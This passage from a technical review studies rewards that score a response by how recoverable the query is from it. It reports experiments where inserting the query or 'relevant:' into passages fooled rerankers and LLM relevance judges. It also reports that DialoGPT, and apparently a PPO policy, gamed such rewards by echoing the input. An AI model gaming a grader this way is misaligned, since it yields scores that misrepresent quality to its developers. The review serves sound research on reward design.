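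It also made results worse on some tasks. When the team reranked BM25's results on 15 further collections, the average quality score rose from 41.6 to 44.9, but it fell from 75.3 to 59.1 on FEVER and from 21.3 to 11.7 on Climate-FEVER. Both are fact-checking collections, where the query is a claim and the search must find evidence for or against it. Sachan and colleagues point out that claims differ from the questions their instruction asks for, and expect that other instructions would help. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score rose from 66.5 to 70.3 on SciFact, where the queries are scientific claims. Another possibility is that a claim is easier to predict from a passage that repeats it than from one with the evidence that would settle it.

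Researchers have continued to use the method with other language models. *Bayesian Active Learning with Gaussian Processes Guided by LLM Relevance Scoring* (2026) still lists it among the ways to rerank passages. However, *Multi-view-guided Passage Reranking with Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models do better when they compare several passages at once, which isn't possible when each passage is scored separately.

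### Why the direction of scoring matters

A language model could instead score the probability of the passage given the question. Sachan and colleagues tried this, and it made the ranking worse than the one they started with. Yerram and colleagues found an even larger difference on NFCorpus, a collection of 3,600 medical documents with 323 queries in plain English. They measured NDCG@10, given here on a scale from 0 to 100, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Their four models scored between 41.7 and 48.1 when they predicted the query from the document, while two models that predicted the document from the query scored 3.9 and 4.0.

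Yerram and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting a complex medical document from a simple query. Bayes' rule shows why that difficulty ruins the ranking:

log p(d|q) = log p(q|d) + log p(d) − log p(q).

The term p(d) is the document's probability before anyone asks a question, and it varies widely between documents. Suppose a model needs 8 bits per word to encode a 200-word technical abstract and 6 bits per word to encode a plain one of the same length. The plain abstract then has a 400-bit advantage. If knowing the query saves only 20 bits, the plain abstract ranks first whatever the user asks. Averaging over the length doesn't help, because the query saves 0.1 bits per word and the gap is 2 bits per word. Predicting the query from the document avoids the problem, since every document is scored on the same few words.

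The difference was much smaller on MS MARCO, a collection of web queries, where the scores were 54.5 to 61.5 in the query-from-document direction and 52.1 to 53.0 in the other. But each query came with only ten candidate passages. If one of the ten is relevant, putting them in random order gives an average score of about 45, so even a poor method gets a respectable score.

Training a model on reversed text gave the best result on MS MARCO, but on NFCorpus an ordinary model with a suitable prompt did better, by 48.1 to 43.2. Predicting the short text from the long one helped on both datasets.

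This supports using p(q|r) to compare responses of different lengths and styles. But the same property also rewards echoing, because a text can also make the query likely by containing it.

### Inserting the query into irrelevant passages

Modern rankers use more than word counts, but adding the query to an irrelevant passage can still make them rank it highly. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) inserted the query one, two or three times at the beginning of random web passages. Embedding models ranked the altered passage against a whole collection, and rerankers ranked it among 100 passages picked by BM25. Two large language models also graded its relevance from 0 to 3. The table shows how often the altered passage came first or, for the two language models, got the top grade.

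| Model | Query inserted once | Twice | Three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base (embedding model) | 0.4% | 9.3% | 17.5% |
| E5-base, fine-tuned (embedding model) | 0.0% | 9.9% | 20.4% |
| MonoT5-base (reranker) | 7.6% | 23.1% | 29.3% |
| MonoT5-large (reranker) | 4.5% | 20.6% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (judge) | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

For the embedding models and rerankers, repetition raised the success rate steeply, as it does in the word-count example. With three insertions of the query, MonoT5-base put the passage in its top five 61% of the time. Testing a single insertion is therefore a poor guide to what a more determined author could achieve. Strings of randomly chosen words often did better than real passages, and BGE-base ranked them first 43.5% of the time after three insertions. For the rerankers, the most effective place to put the query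 was usually the beginning, which is also where chatbots usually restate a question. With MonoT5-base, the success rate of a single insertion fell from 7.6% at the beginning to 3.7% in the middle and zero at the end.

Rankers that read text as a prompt can also be manipulated with words from the prompt instead of the query. MonoT5's input is the query, the document and the word "Relevant:", and its score is the probability that the next word is "true". Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) tested this weakness in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*. On one set of queries, putting five copies of "relevant:" at the start of a passage raised it by an average of 64 places out of 1,000 with the base model. The trick didn't work on the 3-billion-parameter version, and it had no effect on BM25, which ignores words that aren't in the query.

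GPT-4o's resistance seems to be fairly new. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models as relevance judges. They inserted the query once into passages of 100 random words. With a short, basic prompt, GPT-4 graded about 26% of these passages as perfectly relevant. More elaborate prompts reduced the error, as did scattering the query words. GPT-4o hardly ever made this error with random words, but it made more mistakes when the query was added to real but irrelevant passages.

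The judges' errors on unaltered passages followed the same pattern. Passages that GPT-4 wrongly called relevant contained 80% of the query words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected. GPT-4's overall agreement with human assessors was still within the range found between humans, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the weakness.

Alaofi and colleagues also tried inserting a statement that the passage was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer. This fooled most of the stronger models less than inserting the query itself did. Wang and colleagues, who compared attacks on FLIP with attacks on judges, may therefore have used the weaker kind of attack on the judges.

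GPT-4o's results don't show that a better model would stop a recoverability reward from favoring echoes. A relevance judge has to decide whether a passage answers the query, so a high grade for nonsense is an error that a more capable judge can avoid. But a high score for a passage that contains the query is correct for a recoverability scorer, which only has to predict the query. None of these insertion tests included a ranker that uses a large language model to score the probability of the query, so we don't know how much the insertions would affect such a ranker.

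Stuffed passages are easier to filter out when they are crude. Tamber and Lin trained a small classifier on altered passages, and on each of seven collections it missed at most 2.2% of those with a query pasted into unrelated text. A second classifier, trained on the same kinds of query insertion but different examples of another attack, missed 10.2% of such passages on one collection and 11.6% on another. Filtering chatbot responses would be harder, because the filter would have to distinguish empty restatements from those that introduce an answer.

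### Relevant passages with false answers

Even a ranker that resisted stuffing would not necessarily rank true passages above false ones. Assessors can call a passage relevant because it addresses the query, and the query doesn't contain the information needed to check the answer. The difference between relevance and correctness is hard to see in the Wikipedia experiments, because a Wikipedia passage that answers a question usually answers it correctly.

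In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) compared documents that repeat words from a question with documents that answer it. They built 250 pairs of documents around simple factual questions, such as who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. For that question, one document repeated the game's name and said that it received mixed reviews. The other named the publisher, Ubisoft, in one sentence surrounded by eight about something else. The eight retrieval models they tested scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs, depending on the model.

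The test was deliberately harsh, because most of the second document was off topic. When the documents differed only in whether the first sentence contained the answer, the best models preferred the one with the answer. However, repeated names, brevity and an early mention of the subject can easily outweigh the presence of an answer.

Fayyaz and colleagues then added a plausible false answer to the document that repeated the name. The retrieval models ranked this document above the one with the true answer every time. GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, answered the questions less accurately with the false document than with no document. The result shows that a writer can get a false answer ranked above a true one by signalling the subject strongly enough. It doesn't show that truth has no effect on ranking when all else is equal, because the two documents also differed in length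 and focus.

### Authors who adapt to the ranker

Keyword stuffing became a standard form of web spam because early search engines relied heavily on the words on a page. Parry and colleagues describe how site owners add keywords, sometimes as text that visitors can't see, to rank higher for chosen topics. Google's spam policies forbid the practice.

Rules are hard to enforce, so search engines also use evidence from outside the text. Query likelihood can include this evidence in p(d), which reflects how good a document is likely to be regardless of the query. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the document is the right one for a query is proportional to p(q|d) × p(d). Most early work gave every document the same p(d), but Zhai and Lafferty note that p(d) can account for links between pages. An author can write "moon rotation" a hundred times, but has less control over whether astronomers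 link to the page. Spammers responded with link farms, groups of sites built to link to one another. Parry and colleagues observe that search engines can fight spam by combining many such signals, and warn that relying on a single neural relevance model would make this harder.

A policy in training resembles a web author who writes for the ranking, but it can adapt much faster because it receives the exact question and a score for every response. The author has to guess what people will search for and may wait weeks to see whether a change worked. The author may also care about readers or a reputation, while only the reward moves the policy away from its starting behaviour.

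The formula for training with a KL penalty multiplies the old policy's probability of a response by a power of p(q|r), so that probability takes the place of p(d) in the search formula. It can limit responses that the starting model would rarely write, such as bare echoes, but it provides no outside evidence comparable to a link from an astronomer. To get such evidence, a developer would have to use something the policy doesn't write, such as a user's verdict, a trusted document or a program that checks the answer.

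## Training dialogue models on the reward, 2016 to 2020

Between 2016 and 2020, dialogue researchers ran the first experiments that trained models on a recoverability reward. Most of these models learned to write somewhat more varied and relevant replies, but DialoGPT learned to repeat the user's message.

The experiments applied the reward with policy gradient methods. The program samples a reply r to a message q, computes its reward and subtracts a baseline b, an estimate of the usual reward. It then adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction

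(reward − b) × ∇ log π(r|q),

where π(r|q) is the policy's probability of the reply and ∇ gives the direction that raises it fastest. As in GRPO, this makes replies that score above the baseline more likely.

### Two chatbots in conversation

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) wanted to prevent loops as well as dull replies. Two copies of an earlier chatbot could end up saying "See you later" back and forth, even though the chatbot already used a backward model to rerank its replies.

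The new policy was a recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. It also had an attention mechanism, which let it look back at individual words of the input. The team first trained it in the ordinary way on about 80 million examples of film dialogue from OpenSubtitles. They then trained it on a mutual-information reward:

(1/N_r) log p(r|history) + (1/N_q) log p(q|r).

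Here the history is the previous two turns, q is the latest one, and N_r and N_q are the lengths of the reply and of q in words. Two fixed models supply the probabilities. This stage of training used a curriculum. At first, the policy learned to match the opening words of the human reply, and the reward applied only to the rest. The team gradually reduced the number of matched words to zero.

In the last stage, two copies of the policy talked to each other for up to five turns, and the mutual-information reward made up half of the total. The other half was split equally between two new rewards:

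- **Ease of answering** is higher when an ordinary dialogue model is unlikely to respond with one of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea". It discourages turns that bring the conversation to a halt.
- **Information flow** is −log of the cosine similarity between a speaker's new turn and that speaker's previous one. It is 0 for identical turns and 2.3 for a similarity of 0.1, so it discourages speakers from repeating themselves.

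Li and colleagues kept the mutual-information reward to stop the policy from earning the other two rewards with ungrammatical or irrelevant replies. None of the three rewards directly penalises repeating the other speaker. But if both speakers echo each other, each soon repeats its own last turn and loses the information-flow reward.

The team tested the result on 1,000 opening messages. A simulated conversation ended when a speaker gave a dull reply or when two consecutive turns by the same speaker shared more than 80% of their words.

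| Measure | Ordinary model | Reranked by mutual information | Trained in simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 2.68 | 3.40 | 4.48 |
| Different word pairs per 100 words | 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

Human judges preferred the trained model to the reranked one by 72% to 12% on five-turn conversations, by 52% to 23% on how easy its replies were to answer, and by only 40% to 36% on the general quality of single replies. The gains were largest on the qualities that the new rewards targeted. The trained model had learned to invite a further reply, for example by answering a question about its age with "I'm 16, why are you asking?"

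The model still fell into longer loops. In one, the speakers took turns asking for each other's name and age, and both always answered that they were Daniel, aged twelve. The information-flow reward did not penalize this because no speaker said the same thing twice in a row.

The policy can't have learned simply to echo, because two echoing chatbots would have triggered the repetition rule within about three turns. But the paper gives no results for a policy trained on mutual information alone, or for one trained without either of the new rewards. Its results therefore show that the combination worked, but not what recoverability contributed.

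### Adding a test for human-like replies

Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) introduced a method called AIM in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*. It combined recoverability with a network trained to distinguish generated replies from human ones.

They justified the recoverability term as a lower bound on mutual information. Nobody knows the true probability of each message given a reply, so a backward model, written here as b(q|r), has to estimate it. For any such model,

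I(Q;R) ≥ H(Q) + average of log b(q|r).

The two sides differ by the average KL divergence between the true distribution and the backward model's, which can't be negative. If identifying a message takes 20 bits, and still takes 8 on average using the backward model and the reply, the reply provides at least 12 bits of information about the message. H(Q) doesn't depend on the policy, so raising the average of log b(q|r) raises the bound.

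The other network, the discriminator, converts the message and a reply into vectors and computes their cosine similarity. It learns to give human replies a higher similarity than generated ones, while the policy learns to reduce this difference. The recoverability term has a weight of 0.1 relative to this adversarial term. An additional loss, with a weight of 0.001, trains the policy to reproduce human replies.

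Zhang and colleagues trained separate models on 2 million exchanges from Reddit and 7 million from Twitter. A second version, DAIM, also trained the backward model adversarially.

| Method | Reddit: BLEU | Reddit: different word pairs per 100 words | Twitter: BLEU | Twitter: different word pairs per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.85 | 15.3 | 0.64 | 8.4 |
| Adversarial term without recoverability | 1.83 | 19.9 | 0.62 | 10.2 |
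| AIM | 2.04 | 20.5 | 0.85 | 9.2 |
| DAIM | 1.93 | 22.0 | 0.81 | 13.7 |
| Reranking with a backward model | 1.87 | 12.7 | 0.80 | 10.5 |

The second row gives the results without the recoverability term. Adding the term raised BLEU on both datasets but had little consistent effect on variety, so its main benefit was to make replies more like what people had said. The study included no corresponding test without the adversarial term, so it can't show whether that term kept the policy from echoing.

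However, AIM wasn't echoing on a large scale. Human replies on Reddit had 61.6 different word pairs per 100 words. If messages were about as varied as replies, a model that copied them would have scored far above AIM's 20.5. It would also have had the highest diversity score of any model in the table, so a high diversity score can come from echoing.

The gains were smaller in human evaluations. Judges found DAIM's replies more informative than the reranked ones by 51.6% to 48.4%, a small but statistically significant difference, and rated the two about equally relevant. They found human replies more informative than DAIM's by 61.5% to 38.5%.

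### DialoGPT learns to parrot

Several of the same researchers then tried recoverability training on DialoGPT, a transformer. In this architecture, which is also behind today's large language models, each new word can draw directly on every earlier word. Zhang and colleagues rewarded each reply by the probability of the message given that reply, and used the average reward of the sampled replies as the baseline.

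The reward on held-out messages rose steadily while the policy converged on repeating the message it had received. Judged by the reward alone, training would have appeared to be going well.

The paper describes this in a few sentences and gives no numbers. It doesn't report how many training steps the collapse took, how often the policy echoed along the way, or which of DialoGPT's three sizes the team trained. The team contrasted the result with their experience of recurrent networks and suggested that transformers' greater expressive power lets them get trapped in such "local optima". They used the backward model only for reranking and left to future work regularised training, which would limit how far the policy could move.

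A copy of the question is about the easiest reply to recover the question from, so the policy had found close to the best solution for its reward. Describing this as a "local optimum" is therefore misleading.

The form of the reward may have hastened the collapse. The paper defines the reward as the probability itself, while the two earlier studies used logarithms. Suppose the backward model gives each word of a ten-word message a probability of 0.1 after an ordinary reply, 0.2 after a more specific one and 0.95 after a copy. The whole message then has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻⁷ or 0.6. With logarithms, the specific reply earns 6.9 nats more than the ordinary one, so training favors specific replies. With raw probabilities, the rewards for the ordinary and specific replies are both practically zero, so if the researchers applied the formula as written, almost the whole training signal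 came from copies.

### Why the other models didn't collapse

The three studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Simulated conversations (2016) | AIM (2018) | DialoGPT (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Recurrent network with attention | Convolutional encoder and recurrent decoder | Transformer |
| Other rewards | Ease of answering, information flow | Adversarial term | None reported |
| Anchor to human text | Forward probability in the reward, human words early in training | Discriminator trained on human replies, small loss for matching them | None reported |
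| Result | Longer conversations | More relevant replies | Repeats the message |

The DialoGPT team's architecture explanation is a conjecture with some indirect support. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings, while models that compress their input into a summary of fixed size cannot. It also found that pretrained transformers copy text much better than such models. AIM's policy had to compress each message into 100 numbers, which would have made exact copying harder to learn. But its messages were at most 53 words long, and the 2016 policy had access to its input through attention, so both models may still have been able to echo.

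Evidence against the conjecture comes from *Adversarial Mutual Information for Text Generation* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2020). They trained both recurrent networks and transformers on a mutual-information reward, using about 11,000 conversations between crowd workers playing assigned characters, and report no parroting with either. With the plain reward, the number of different word pairs per 100 words in the transformer's output rose only from 34.7 to 35.6, so training may have changed the model too little to make it collapse. Wang and colleagues also reported no such collapse when they later trained a transformer on FLIP.

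Pan and colleagues found a milder failure in which replies focused on a single word of the conversation. In one example, someone tells a kindergarten teacher that her job must be fun, and the model trained on the plain reward replies for her, "Do you watch game of thrones?" The researchers attributed this to a strong connection with the word "fun". A transformer with only ordinary training on the conversations replied "I do it for a living", which was duller but more suitable.

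The companion rewards might also explain the difference, but neither earlier study tested a model without them. Pan and colleagues used an adversarial term that could help prevent echoing. They argue that if the backward model keeps learning from the policy's replies, it learns to reconstruct messages even from uninformative replies. They therefore trained it to do worse on generated replies and better on human ones. If the policy began to echo, the reward for echoing would then fall. Judges preferred the transformer trained this way to the one trained on the plain reward by 54% to 28%, but the researchers didn't test how the adversarial term affected echoing.

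The best-tested explanation is the KL penalty, which keeps a model's output close to human text, though the test used other rewards. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent chatbots on 14,232 recorded exchanges, with and without the penalty. The rewards included positive reactions from users, longer conversations and asking questions. Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 words, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, its language stayed plausible. Users' ratings on five seven-point scales added up to 14.0 with the penalty and 11.9 without it.

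Recurrent networks can therefore exploit a reward severely when nothing keeps their output close to human text. The 2016 model's reward provided part of this constraint, because its forward term, like a KL penalty, favours replies to which the starting model assigns high probability. Unlike a KL penalty, the forward term doesn't also encourage variety.

A KL penalty doesn't make the reward itself a good one, however. Jaques and colleagues also trained eight chatbots with the penalty, each on a different reward. One reward was similarity in meaning between the user's message and the reply, the closest of the eight to recoverability. The chatbot trained on it had the lowest total rating, 12.4, compared with 15.4 for the one rewarded for positive sentiment. The ratings are uncertain by about 1.4 to 1.8 points each way, so the low ranking is only suggestive.

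None of these studies kept the recoverability reward fixed and changed only one of the other factors: the architecture, the companion rewards or the anchor. DialoGPT's collapse shows that this reward can produce a model that echoes the question, but not which missing safeguard would have prevented it.

### Copying and its remedies

Chatbots can copy or list keywords even without recoverability training. In *What makes a good conversation?*, See, Roller and colleagues (2019) made a recurrent chatbot favour words related to the user's last message by adding a bonus for each one. When asked whether it often went for coffee, the chatbot with no bonus said that it did when not playing the piano. With a moderate bonus, it said "I do, usually at starbucks." With a large one, it stuffed its reply with keywords: "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc." In tests with more than 100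 crowd workers per setting, none of the four settings did better than leaving the bonus out.

Echoing is a particular problem for chatbots that choose from a stock of existing replies. Fedorenko, Smetanin and Rodichev (2017), in *Avoiding Echo-Responses in a Retrieval-Based Conversation System*, trained a recurrent network on 79 million Twitter exchanges to score how well a reply matches a message. They used real pairs as good examples and random pairs as bad ones. When the candidate replies in the test included the messages, the network usually ranked the user's own message first or second.

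To fix this, they added each message, paired with itself, to the bad examples. The copy's average position, counting the top as zero, moved down from 0.9 to 19.4. The correct reply appeared in the top two 29% of the time, up from 18%. Simply deleting exact copies from the results raised that figure from 18% to 26%, but left paraphrases in place, such as "What is the purpose of existence?" in reply to a question about the purpose of living. Even the retrained network gave the copy a higher average score than the correct reply.

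AIM's discriminator also compares vectors for a message and a reply, but its bad examples are the policy's own replies. If the policy had started to echo, its echoes would have become bad examples for the discriminator. This may be how the adversarial term kept AIM from echoing.

Another remedy acts on the policy directly. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, fine-tuned a transformer with a penalty for copying from its context, which includes the conversation so far and any background text. The model writes a reply, and a program marks each word that belongs to a sequence already in the context. Each marked word w adds

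−log(1 − p(w))

to the training loss, where p(w) is the model's probability of the word at that point. The penalty is 2.3 for a copied word with a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 for one with a probability of 0.1. Ordinary training on human replies continues alongside it, and a weight α balances the two.

The researchers tested the penalty on ConvAI2, in which speakers play assigned characters, and Wizard of Wikipedia, in which the model can draw on encyclopedia text. F1 measures word overlap with the human reply.

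| Dataset | Training | Word sequences copied from the context | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | Ordinary | 11.3% | 0.199 |
| ConvAI2 | With copying penalty | 3.3% | 0.194 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Ordinary | 44.1% | 0.368 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | With copying penalty | 22.9% | 0.346 |

The penalty greatly reduced copying and slightly reduced overlap with human replies. On Wizard of Wikipedia, people copied 16.0% of their word sequences, so some copying is normal and a developer wouldn't want to eliminate it. On that dataset, the penalty also raised repetition within a single reply from 1.4% to 3.7%. The team didn't ask people whether they preferred the replies with less copying.

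Training did not reward these models for copying more than they had learned to from human text. A recoverability reward would encourage copying, which the penalty discourages. The policy could earn the reward and avoid the penalty by paraphrasing the message, since the penalty covers only exact sequences of words.

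## Training large language models on the reward, 2024 to 2026

Researchers who trained large language models on recoverability rewards mostly report improvement without parroting. Wang and colleagues counted echoes before and after training with FLIP and found no increase. But their run was short, and a related reward for revealing a hidden label often led to collapse when nothing kept the policy near its starting point.

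### FLIP as a training reward

Wang and colleagues trained OLMo 3 Think, an open model with 7 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They started from a version that had been trained on preference pairs but not yet on problems with checkable answers. They used 12,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. OLMo wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters guessed the instruction behind each response.

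The training algorithm, GRPO, divides each response's lead over its group's average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a response that scores higher than seven equal ones is reinforced equally strongly however small its lead. If seven responses score 0.30 and an echo scores 0.90, the echo's rescaled score is about 2.6, and it would be the same if the echo scored 0.31.

For comparison, the team trained the same policy using the same small Qwen3 models as judges that rated each response from 1 to 10. Neither kind of training used a KL penalty. The table shows the scores on five benchmarks: BBH (reasoning), GPQA (expert-written science questions), IFEval and IFBench (following precise instructions) and Minerva Math.

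| Policy | BBH | GPQA | IFEval | IFBench | Minerva Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.5 | 44.9 | 75.4 | 18.8 | 89.1 | 62.3 |
| Judge, 1.7B | 85.5 | 42.9 | 78.0 | 19.5 | 91.8 | 63.5 |
| FLIP, 1.7B | 85.8 | 43.1 | 81.3 | 20.5 | 92.3 | 64.6 |
| Judge, 4B | 86.1 | 44.6 | 78.2 | 19.6 | 91.8 | 64.1 |
| FLIP, 4B | 86.3 | 46.4 | 78.6 | 20.1 | 93.0 | 64.9 |

FLIP raised the average by 2.3 points with the smaller guessing model and 2.6 with the larger, beating the judge by about one point in each case. The largest gain was on IFEval, which fits with the finding that FLIP is good at detecting responses that depart from the request.

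Training with the judges' scores also gave at least half the gain that FLIP did, even though the judges had been poor at picking the best of four responses in the benchmark tests. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the training itself, whatever the reward. The policy might, for example, learn to finish its reasoning within the length limit. A run with random scores would show how much of the gain needs an informative reward, but Wang and colleagues don't report one. They also give only one result for each combination of reward and benchmark, so FLIP's one-point lead over the judges could partly be chance.

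The same caution applies to the maths result. Scores on Minerva Math rose by 3.2 and 3.9 points with FLIP, but by 2.7 with either judge, so recoverability added at most about a point. On GPQA, the policy trained with the smaller guessing model scored lower than it had before training.

Wang and colleagues say they saw no growth in response length when they trained the policy with FLIP, even though longer responses usually give a guesser more clues.

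### Counting the echoes

Wang and colleagues compared the policy's responses to IFBench before training and at step 400 to find out whether FLIP had taught it to restate its instructions.

| Response contains | Before training | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompt, word for word | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Part of the prompt, word for word | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| A paraphrase of the prompt | 34.3% | 35.3% |

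The percentages are consistent with a set of 300 responses, in which full copies fell from 16 to 7 and partial copies from 88 to 61. If the three categories don't overlap, the share of responses with any restatement fell from 69% to 58%.

The researchers argue that copying the instruction earns no direct reward, because the guessing model treats a restated prompt as more text to summarise. They also argue that restating the instruction often makes a response worse, which further discourages copying.

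The training run is some evidence that copies earned little. Each step used 24 prompts and 192 responses, so the policy wrote 76,800 responses in 400 steps. If it initially restated WildChat prompts in full as often as IFBench prompts, then at that rate about 4,000 responses would have been full restatements, and about a third of the groups of eight would have contained at least one. Training would then have had many chances to reinforce copying, and the share of full copies should have grown if they had regularly scored above the other responses in their groups.

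FLIP's prompt helps explain why they might not. It instructs the guessing model to keep its guess concise and not to follow the response's phrasing. Suppose a user pastes in a 200-word request, and the guess has 25 words, all of which occur in the request. F1 is then 50/225, or 0.22, and copying the whole request into the response can't raise it unless the guess becomes longer. The incentive to copy is stronger for short requests, since a ten-word guess can match a ten-word request exactly.

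The argument about quality is weaker, because FLIP doesn't measure quality. A restatement that made the response worse would lose reward only if it also made the instruction harder to guess.

The paraphrase figure is less reassuring than the others. With 300 responses, the one-point change is consistent with a true effect between a fall of about seven points and a rise of about nine. Paraphrase is also the kind of echo most likely to persist under this reward, because a guesser that ignores exact phrasing can still recover the request from a reworded version.

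The count also comes from one checkpoint of one policy. Step 400 is less than one pass through the 12,000 prompts, and the learning rate was low, at one in a million. Wang and colleagues don't report how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the optimisation pressure in this run can't be compared with that in the selection experiments. They don't give echo counts for the policies trained with judges either. Verbatim copying might have fallen just as much under any reward that taught the policy to answer directly.

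Another difficulty is that the training prompts were ordinary chat requests, while the echo count used prompts with exact constraints. The paper also doesn't specify whether the guessing model saw the policy's written reasoning, or whether the echo count included it. Such reasoning often begins by restating what the user wants. If the guessing model saw that restatement, the policy had little to gain from repeating the request in its answer.

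### Learning from answers to the wrong prompt

Nam and colleagues' Mutual Information Preference Optimization (MIPO) trains a model with DPO on pairs of responses, one to the real prompt and one to a random prompt.

The link with PMI comes from treating each pair as a guessing game. Someone sees two responses, a and b, and knows that the starting model wrote one of them for question q and the other for a random question. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a is the reply to q are

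[p₀(a|q) × p₀(b)] / [p₀(b|q) × p₀(a)] = exp(PMI(a) − PMI(b)),

where p₀ is the starting model, which also defines the PMI. If a is 1,000 times more probable after q than on average, and b is only twice as probable, the odds are 500 to 1.

DPO trains the policy π to estimate the same odds, but writes them as exp(s(a) − s(b)), where

s(r) = β log [π(r|q) / p₀(r|q)].

With enough pairs, the best estimate makes s(r) equal to PMI(r) plus a constant that depends only on the question. Rearranging gives

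π(r|q) ∝ p₀(r|q) × exp(PMI(r)/β).

Nam and colleagues set β to 0.1, which corresponds to α = 10 in the theory of training with a KL penalty. In the earlier four-way example, an echo already dominates at a much lower α. But their training stopped far short of the theoretical optimum. They used learning rates of at most 10⁻⁶ and mostly made a single pass through the data.

Off-topic pairs also soon have little effect on training. DPO weights each pair by the probability that the policy gives to the wrong choice, which starts at one half and falls to about one in 1,000 once the estimated odds reach 1,000 to 1 in favor of the right choice. The policy can reach those odds just by making the off-topic response even less likely as a reply to q. It would almost never have written that response anyway, so its actual replies may hardly change.

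### On-topic comparisons taught more

Most of Nam and colleagues' experiments were on personalisation. The model receives a request and a description of the user, such as "Explain random variables" from someone with a maths PhD or from a child in seventh grade. The reward is the PMI between the response and the description, given the request, so a response earns a high reward only if it is more probable for this user than for users in general.

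This let them produce the rejected response by answering the same request without the description, answering it for a different user, or reusing a response to a different request from a different user. The table shows the share of comparisons that Qwen2.5-1.5B won or tied on two personalisation tests, as judged by a larger Qwen model. On Community Alignment, the smaller model competed against responses that real users had preferred, and on Multifaceted Bench against responses by GPT-4o.

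| Method | Community Alignment | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without the user's description | 25.5% | 15.5% |
| Untrained, with the description | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| MIPO, rejected response to a different request and user | 71.8% | 40.9% |
| MIPO, rejected response for a different user | 68.0% | 56.0% |
| MIPO, rejected response without the description | 78.8% | 74.6% |
| PPO on PMI under the changing policy | 39.7% | 36.9% |

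On Multifaceted Bench, off-topic rejected responses added less than two points, while rejected responses to the same request without the description added 35. A model learns mainly from whatever differs between the two responses in a pair. If the responses are about different subjects, the pair mostly teaches the model to stay on topic. The 78.8% that MIPO reached on Community Alignment therefore doesn't show what random prompts can achieve.

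On Multifaceted Bench, Nam and colleagues also tried strings of random characters as the rejected text. These are very easy to tell from the preferred response, but training with them did not improve Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, which won 79.8% of comparisons both before and after. It won 89.7% when the rejected texts were responses written for other users.

The judge is instructed to give a low score to a general response and a high score to one that addresses the user's stated preference, so a response can score well by echoing that preference. In one of the paper's examples, a user likes answers that are thoughtful about "dietary restrictions, cultural tastes, or health-related matters", and asks why a speaker in a dialogue has decided to join a colleague for a salad. The MIPO-trained model answers under the headings "Dietary Preferences", "Cultural Tastes", "Health-Related Matters"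 and "Social Interaction". The first three headings come from the user's description, and nothing in the dialogue supports the response's suggestion that the speaker has a cultural preference for salads. Still, the response answers the question, which the default response misread. One example can't show how common echoing is, and Nam and colleagues don't report how many responses restate the user's preference.

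### When the policy's own probabilities set the reward

The bottom row of the table shows results from PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward based on PMI under the policy being trained. The win rate on Community Alignment fell by 24 points, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points across runs that differed only in their random seed. Nam and colleagues attribute this version's weak results to reward hacking.

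That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The paper's example responses come from the default and MIPO-trained models, so they don't show whether the PPO policy echoed its prompts, wrote nonsense or failed in some other way. PPO also didn't always fail, since it beat prompting in about half of the 15 combinations of model and test. The settings listed for PPO include a KL weight of only 0.001, which would have done little to keep the policy close to the original model.

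SAMI, which Fränken and colleagues introduced in 2024, shows that a changing score doesn't always cause trouble. It raises a response's probability under the written principles behind it, relative to both that response's probability under other principles and the probability of other responses under the same principles. Both comparisons use the current policy, so the score changes during training.

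Nam and colleagues adapted SAMI to personalisation by replacing the principles with user descriptions. This version beat prompting in 14 of the 15 combinations. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it reached 72.8% on Community Alignment and 64.7% on Multifaceted Bench. It equalled or beat MIPO in seven combinations, even though MIPO's figures are the best from several choices of rejected response.

The probabilities change during training in both SAMI and the PPO version, but SAMI learns from responses sampled beforehand, so it can't keep generating new text that exploits the latest version of the score. Continual sampling may therefore have contributed as much to the poor PPO results as the changing score did. SAMI can still over-optimise, as its developers' warning about gibberish shows.

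### Maths gains without comparing right and wrong

Nam and colleagues also tested MIPO on school maths (GSM8K and SVAMP) and on two sets of multiple-choice science questions. These problems had no user description to leave out, so every rejected response came from a different problem. As a check, they also fine-tuned the same models to imitate the preferred responses, without comparing them to rejected ones. The table gives the average accuracy over the four tests.

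| Model | Before training | Imitating the preferred responses | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 37.7% | 35.5% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 74.7% | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 72.6% | 66.9% | 75.2% |
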